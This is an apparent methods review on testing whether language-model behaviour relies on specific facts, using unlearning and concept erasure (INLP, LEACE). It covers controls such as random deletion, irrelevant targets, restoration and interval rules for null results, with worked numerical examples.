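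All of these tests used models that were small by 2026 standards, from 124 million to about 9 billion parameters, and most used information that researchers had taught by fine-tuning. Facts learned in pretraining may be harder to remove, as Deeb and Roger found. Kaleem's suppressed anchors hide facts in only one way, behind unchanged lower layers, so a probe that finds them there could miss facts hidden differently. Tests on somewhat larger models with other arrangements are feasible, since Boglioni and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on six groups of invented people, with the training for each group changing its own random 5% of the weights in the layers used for storage.

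A more basic limit is that these studies test only whether a diagnostic can detect a fact. To check that unlearning correctly shows whether a behaviour relies on that fact, researchers would need a model with one behaviour known to rely on it and another known not to.

The closest experiment so far used an artificial grammar. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sequences built by repeatedly replacing each symbol with a pair of others. In one version, every symbol had six interchangeable replacement rules. They then fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only three of the six. The share of the other three rules in the model's output soon fell from half to almost zero.

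After fine-tuning, the model no longer produced the deleted rules, but it could still interpret them. When the earlier part of a sequence followed those rules, it predicted the last token almost as well as possible, which requires interpreting them. This ability lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps than the model took to stop producing the rules. A researcher who treated the fine-tuning as unlearning because the model no longer produced the rules would have found its predictions unchanged and wrongly inferred that they did not rely on the rules.

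After much longer training, the internal representations of the deleted rules drifted away from those of the rules they had been interchangeable with, and the predictions got worse at about the same time. Predictions for sequences that used only the kept rules stayed accurate, so the late change correctly indicated reliance, whereas the early null result had been false. The time before the output changed was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time before the representations changed was inversely proportional to its square. If unlearning behaves similarly, a low learning rate, which researchers choose to limit side effects, also lengthens the period in which a null result is likely to be false.

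## Checks that make a reading interpretable

Researchers were deleting concepts from models' activations to measure reliance before unlearning became a way to do so. They erase a property such as grammatical number while the model runs, without changing its parameters, and see whether the output changes. Their readings were wrong in many of the same ways as readings from unlearning, and several of their controls also work for unlearning.

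### Erasing a concept from activations

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues asked which grammatical properties BERT, an early language model, uses to predict words. They erased each property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe to detect the property and then erases the directions the probe relies on. They repeated these steps until new probes did no better than guessing the most common answer.

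Almost any deletion harms a model, so "Amnesic Probing" compares erasing a property with deleting the same number of random directions. If the random deletion does as much harm, the result is no evidence that the model used the property. A second control gives the model the true value of the erased property as an extra input, retrains the layers after the erasure, and checks whether accuracy recovers.

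Erasing dependency labels, which record roles such as subject and object, cut the model's accuracy from 94% to 7%. But deleting 738 random directions cut it to 12%, so only 5 of the 87 lost points were specific to the labels. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing the most common answer. But erasing information about phrase boundaries didn't reduce the model's accuracy at all, so the model stored this information without using it at that stage.

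Restoring the dependency labels brought accuracy back only to 74%, which suggests that INLP had also deleted other information. Restoring coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, raised accuracy to 97%, above the original 94%. Part of that gain came from the added input and retraining, which also raised an intact model's accuracy by three to four points. A restored model should therefore be compared with an intact model given the same kind of input and retraining.

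*LEACE* (2023) introduced a more precise eraser, least-squares concept erasure. A linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. LEACE makes those averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}P\,W\,\big(x-\mathbb{E}[X]\big).$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. To erase parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions and INLP removed 360. The choice of eraser also changed which layer showed the largest effect, from layer 6 with INLP to layer 11 with LEACE.

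Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiments with three erasers. Mean projection uses the average activation for each value of the property to find the directions to erase. Each cell gives word-prediction accuracy after erasing the property, then after deleting the same number of random directions. Accuracy before any deletion was 94.1%.

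| Property | INLP, 2020 (%) | INLP, repeated (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 7.1 / 12.3 | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Fine parts of speech | 12.3 / 56.5 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 61.9 / 89.7 | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In the repeated INLP runs, deleting random directions did more harm than erasing the property itself for two of the three properties. For fine parts of speech, this reversed the 2020 result, apparently because INLP needed to remove 765 directions instead of 585. With the other two erasers, random deletion did almost no harm, so nearly all of the drop was specific to the property. The drop for dependency labels was 7 points with LEACE, compared with 87 in 2020.

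### Erasing too much or too little

Random deletion can't reveal every side effect. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may learn features that only correlate with the concept. If most of the nurses in a dataset are women, a probe for gender may partly use profession, and deleting its direction then damages the model's information about professions. They proved that this can happen even when the gender features alone would give perfect accuracy, because the correlated features help the probe separate the two groups by a wider margin.

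One test applied INLP to classifiers that could not have learned to use the concept, because it never varied in their training data. One such classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Erasing the concept should not have affected accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for erasure. A researcher who looked only at the drop would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation. A random control would probably not have prevented the mistake, since random directions seldom coincide with the features that the probe had confused with the concept.

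Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned these two failures into scores. They trained separate validation probes to read the target property and another property before and after an intervention. For the removal of a property with $k$ possible values, completeness is

$$C = 1-\frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta\big(\hat P,\ \text{uniform}\big),$$

where $\hat P$ is the validation probe's prediction afterwards and $\delta$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after an attempt to remove number, $\delta$ is 0.4 and completeness is only 0.2. Selectivity is $S = 1-\delta(\hat P_j, P_j)/m$, where $P_j$ and $\hat P_j$ are the predictions for the other property before and after, and $m$ is the largest distance possible. Reliability is their harmonic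 mean, $2CS/(C+S)$, which is low if either is low.

On BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness, 0.78 for selectivity and 0.46 for reliability. AlterRep, which uses the same probes but turns singular into plural instead of deleting grammatical number, scored 1.00, 0.72 and 0.83 on the same measures. Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion itself is the problem, because the subject of an English sentence is always either singular or plural. The validation probes were not trained on activations like those after deletion, so some of INLP's low score may come from the probes.

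Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same scores to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their intervention needs no probe and shifts the activations in whatever direction makes "are" more likely and "is" less likely. It scored higher for reliability than earlier methods. But an intervention aimed at the output words would change the verb whether or not the model normally uses its representation of number. Unlearning that blocks the word "Tromsø" has the same weakness, even if it scores high for completeness and selectivity.

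### Confirming that unlearning reached the fact

Testing the model after unlearning with questions in wordings it did not see during unlearning guards against a false null reading, in which the behaviour seems not to rely on the fact only because the model can still use it. This check takes minutes and needs no further training. The researcher should include wordings close to how the behaviour uses the fact, and score the answers in more than one way. In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026), unlearning made worked solutions less likely but short final answers more likely, so the two measures disagreed about whether the model had forgotten.

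Comparing the unlearned model with one that was never taught the fact guards against the opposite error, treating an extremely unlikely answer as a sign of ignorance. Kaleem recommends reporting behavioural results only alongside those of a never-taught model. For invented facts, producing one takes one more short training run, or several to account for variation between runs. This comparison measures reliance directly, so unlearning is mainly useful when no never-taught model exists for a fact. Before using it there, the researcher should confirm on a few invented facts that the two measurements agree.

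### Unlearning an irrelevant target

Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran an irrelevant-step control on FUR, and researchers can apply the same control to single facts. It guards against attributing a change to the target when any similar disturbance would have caused it, but it doubles the number of unlearning runs.

The two targets need to match in how strongly unlearning them affects the model, as well as in length. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* compared two forget sets of 236 examples each, using the same number of training passes. One contained an expanded set of the target facts, and the other also included facts that support them. With all five unlearning methods, the second set did more damage to knowledge that the model should have kept.

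A better-matched control would use an irrelevant fact that the model knows about as well as the target. The researcher should adjust the training until both facts have lost a similar amount of probability, then compare the damage on the same held-out questions. Studies of activations already match their random controls closely. *Prune to Probe* (2026) uses random sets with the same number of components in the same layers, and *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) uses random directions of the same length as the real edit, averaged over five seeds.

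Kumar and colleagues' result suggests that one distant control isn't enough, because unlearning may do the most damage to knowledge correlated with the target. In the Maren example, it would help to add two nearer controls, using facts that aren't needed to work out whether she was born north of the Arctic Circle. Unlearning another botanist's birthplace would show whether the Arctic answer changes whenever the model loses a fact of that form, and unlearning Maren's work on mosses would show whether it changes whenever unlearning disturbs the model's handling of her name.

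### Varying the strength, the method and the run

A single setting can give a positive or a null result by luck, so the researcher should unlearn both the target and the irrelevant fact at several strengths. If the answer relies on the target, unlearning the target should change it more often than unlearning the irrelevant fact does, even while side effects are still small. If only side effects change the answer, both rates of change should rise together as the strength increases.

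Varying the strength of unlearning without the second target is much less informative. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) increased unlearning from 10% to 50%, with five random seeds at each level, and accuracy on the target material fell from about 0.75 to below 0.5. The study attributes the decline to lost knowledge, partly because the original model's score stayed level. That steady score rules out noise in the test, but not general damage to the model, which also grows with the strength of unlearning.

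Canby and colleagues found that when they increased the strength of some of their interventions past the most reliable setting, the effect on BERT's answers kept growing while selectivity fell. The strength that changes the most answers can therefore also have the most side effects.

Repeating the measurement with a second unlearning method guards against mistaking one method's side effects for reliance. In *LEACE*, two erasers that both make a concept invisible to linear classifiers had very different effects on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Erasing parts of speech from every layer raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with the other eraser. Random deletion left it at 0.69. Using only the second eraser would have made the estimated effect about two and a half times as large. For unlearning, NPO and RMU would make a useful pair because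 they work very differently. Agreement between them would still be weak evidence if both had blocked only certain wordings.

Repeated runs show how much of a reading is due to chance in training. Each repeat should use a new random seed and a new irrelevant fact, since any one irrelevant fact may be unusually disruptive. The researcher also needs a rule for failed runs. For Qwen3, Kaleem chose a learning rate on the first seed, kept it for the others, and excluded any run that missed the limits on forgetting and damage. Tuning each failed run until it passed would have hidden how often the method fails.

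Running every combination of two targets, three strengths and two methods, with five repeats of each, takes 60 unlearning runs, whereas a measurement without these checks takes one. If each run takes 20 minutes, the time FUR needed per question, all 60 take 20 hours. A smaller design repeats one main setting five times for each target, then adds one run at each of the two other strengths and one with the other method. This makes 16 runs for two targets, which take a little over five hours.

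### Putting the fact back

Restoration tests whether an answer changed because the fact was missing. The researcher supplies the fact again, most easily by stating it in the prompt, and sees whether the original answer returns.

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) found in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* that putting an unlearned fact back in the prompt often fails to restore the answer, for reasons unrelated to reliance. They made two models unlearn some of TOFU's fictional authors, then asked about those authors with the correct information in the prompt. On the smaller model, the score fell almost to zero after gradient ascent, gradient difference or RMU, and by more than 15% after the two gentlest methods, one of which was NPO. An answer that stays changed after the fact is restored may therefore mean only that the model can no longer use the fact, even when the prompt states it. Asking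 for the fact directly, with the same prompt, would reveal this.

Peng and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a term to the unlearning loss that rewards the model for answering as the original did when the prompt contains the fact. Average scores on such prompts rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on one model and from 0.62 to 0.97 on the other, while forgetting changed little. A reliance experiment that uses this term should keep the behaviour under test out of the term's training examples, because otherwise the model would be trained to give the answer that restoration is supposed to bring back.

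A successful restoration is also ambiguous. Suppose the model had guessed from Maren's name that she was born in the far north, and a side effect of unlearning then changed its answer. Stating in the prompt that she was born in Tromsø would restore the original answer, although the model had never used the birthplace. The researcher should therefore add the same statement to the prompt of the model that unlearned an irrelevant fact. That model still has the birthplace, so any answers restored there were not lost because the birthplace was missing.

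Retraining the model on the fact avoids the difficulty with prompts, but relearning experiments have shown that it may also repair general damage. The matching control is to retrain another copy of the unlearned model on an unrelated fact for the same number of steps.

### Known cases and null readings

To find out how often unlearning detects real reliance, the researcher needs behaviours whose dependence on a fact is already known. One way to create them is to teach copies of a model different birthplaces for the same invented person. If the Arctic answer changes with the birthplace across the copies, it relies on the birthplace, and the researcher knows this without using unlearning. Answers that were the same before the model learned a birthplace and in every copy afterwards can serve as cases without reliance, much like Kumar and colleagues' classifiers.

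The researcher then unlearns the birthplaces and counts the changes in each group. If unlearning changes only 6 of 20 answers known to rely on the fact, the procedure misses most reliance, and an unchanged answer elsewhere is weak evidence that the model didn't rely on what was unlearned. Known cases can also expose software errors. In an unpublished version of Kaleem's study, a bug in how the code padded short prompts made a model that knew every fact appear to know only about a third of them.

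As a last check, the researcher sets a rule for interpreting null readings before seeing the results. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of concept probes, counts two probes as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval around their difference lies close to zero. In one comparison the difference was 0.004, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.012. The interval includes zero, but the study did not count the probes as equivalent because the difference could still have been too large.

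A similar rule for unlearning could require that the model fails to give the fact in unseen wordings, that the procedure has detected most of the known cases, and that the interval excludes any effect large enough to matter. If any condition failed, the result would be inconclusive. The survey by Xu and colleagues sets a comparable standard for claims that unlearning has removed something. Under that standard, thresholds must be set in advance, and a claim is unsupported if a test is missing.

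### An example with numbers

Suppose a researcher has 200 yes-or-no questions, each of which seems to rely on a different fact. For each question, the researcher unlearns that fact from one fresh copy of the model and a matched irrelevant fact from another.

| | Changed after irrelevant fact | Unchanged after irrelevant fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed after target fact | 40 | 48 | 88 |
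| Unchanged after target fact | 20 | 92 | 112 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Unlearning the target changed 44% of the answers, but unlearning irrelevant facts changed 30%, so only 14 percentage points can be attributed to the targets. With the same correction for overlap as in the FUR control, the share of answers that relied on their target facts is 0.14/0.70, or 20%.

The table also shows why the experiment can't determine whether a particular answer relied on the target fact. Forty-eight answers changed only after the target was removed, but 20 changed only after an irrelevant fact was removed, so perhaps 20 of the 48 changes were accidental too.

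The uncertainty depends on the questions that changed in one condition and not the other. With $b = 48$, $c = 20$ and $n = 200$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{200}\sqrt{68-\frac{28^2}{200}} \approx 0.040,$$

and the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 22 points. Some effect specific to the targets is likely, though its size is uncertain. With the same percentages from 50 questions, the interval would run from −2 to 30, and the experiment would not establish any effect. Neither interval includes the variation between training runs, which only repeats can measure.

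The researcher now states each target fact in the prompt and asks the questions again in both conditions. Here are three possible outcomes, with the share of answers that still differ from the original model's.

| | After target fact (%) | After irrelevant fact (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before restoration | 44 | 30 | 14 |
| Outcome A | 31 | 28 | 3 |
| Outcome B | 42 | 29 | 13 |
| Outcome C | 24 | 10 | 14 |

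Outcome A supports reliance, because most of the extra changes disappear once the fact is available again. In outcome B they remain. The most likely explanation is damage to related knowledge, provided the model can repeat the fact from the prompt. If it can't, the restoration failed and the original estimate stands. In outcome C the restoration adds no support for reliance, because 20 points of change disappear in both columns, which means the prompt was helping the model to answer whether or not it had lost the fact.

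A null result would have been harder to establish. Suppose the rates had been 31% and 30%, and the researcher had decided beforehand that a 5-point difference would matter. If the number of answers that changed in only one condition had stayed the same, the 90% interval would run from about −6 to 8 points, and the result would be inconclusive. Even with a measured difference of zero, the researcher would need about 370 questions to exclude a 5-point effect.

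### When retraining is out of reach

Most of these checks need access to a model's parameters but not to its original training. The table marks a check's use in reliance experiments as "proposed" if none of the named studies tested that use.

| Check | Extra work | Feasible for a large model? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen wordings | Testing only | Yes | Published: Kaleem, Yang and Yeung |
| Never-taught model | One or more training runs | For planted facts only | Published: Kaleem, Yang and Yeung |
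| Irrelevant target | Twice the unlearning runs | Yes | Published: Mitsuhashi and colleagues. Matching by damage and nearer controls: proposed |
| Several strengths | Two runs per strength | Yes | Published for the target alone: Tutek and colleagues. With an irrelevant target: proposed |
| Second method | Two runs, plus tuning | Yes | Published for erasure: *LEACE*. For unlearning: proposed |
| Restoration | Testing, or a short training run | Yes | Published for erasure: Elazar and colleagues. For unlearning: proposed |
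| Repeated runs | Two runs per repeat | For unlearning, not for the original training | Published: Kaleem |
| Known reliance | Planting and testing facts | For planted facts only | Published for erasure, without reliance: Kumar and colleagues. For unlearning: proposed |
| Rule for null readings | More questions | Yes | Published for probes: *Decodability Is Not Validity*. For unlearning: proposed |

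Researchers can test unlearning on a large model by briefly fine-tuning it on invented facts and using the model from before that training as the reference that never learned them. If unlearning gives wrong readings on these facts, the researcher has good reason to distrust it on others. Correct readings are weaker evidence that it works on other facts, because Deeb and Roger found that facts from fine-tuning are easier to unlearn than facts from pretraining.

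Without a model that was never taught the fact, a researcher can still claim that unlearning it changed more answers than equally strong unlearning of irrelevant facts, and report the difference with its interval. If restoring the fact removes the difference, they can also claim that some of the answers relied on it. The difference doesn't measure how strong that reliance was, because the unlearned model may assign the fact a lower probability than a model that never learned it would. A null reading from a large model should be treated as inconclusive, however narrow its interval, unless there are known cases that resemble the fact under test.
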